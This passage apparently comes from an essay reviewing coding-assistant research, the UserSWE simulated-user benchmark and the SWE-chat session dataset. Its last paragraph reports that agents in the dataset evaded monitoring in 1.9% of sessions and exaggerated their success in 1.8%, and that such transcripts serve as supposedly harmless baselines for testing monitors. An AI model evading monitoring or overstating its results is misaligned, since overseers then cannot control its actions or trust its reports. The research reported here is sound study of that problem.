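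In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that real developers don't keep to one type. They studied 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant and found that people change how they interact with it from turn to turn. Their simulated user may describe a bug clearly or vaguely, and may suggest a correct, irrelevant or wrong cause, or none. On 72 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most after one turn (32%), while GPT-6 Astra solved the most after eight (82%).

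The objection is a fair one to make about the benchmark that borrowed the nitpicker, and *SWE-chat* gives it some support. *SWE-chat* labels each whole session with one type, but a user's sessions matched that user's most frequent type only about 75% of the time. Some mismatches will be labelling errors, since the LLM that assigned the types agreed with the human reference labels in 69 of 100 cases.

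Safety researchers also use the dataset. According to Baumann and colleagues, the research group Transluce found that agents seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9% of the sessions and exaggerated their success in 1.8%. Another team uses the same transcripts as examples of harmless behaviour when testing monitors, although the evasion finding suggests that some may not be harmless. The *SWE-chat* team is concerned with everyday supervision. Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns, and the team warns that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to ask for guidance. Baumann's Hugging Face profile also lists AILuminate, a safety benchmark for AI systems, among his papers, but it has too many authors to show much about his own opinions.
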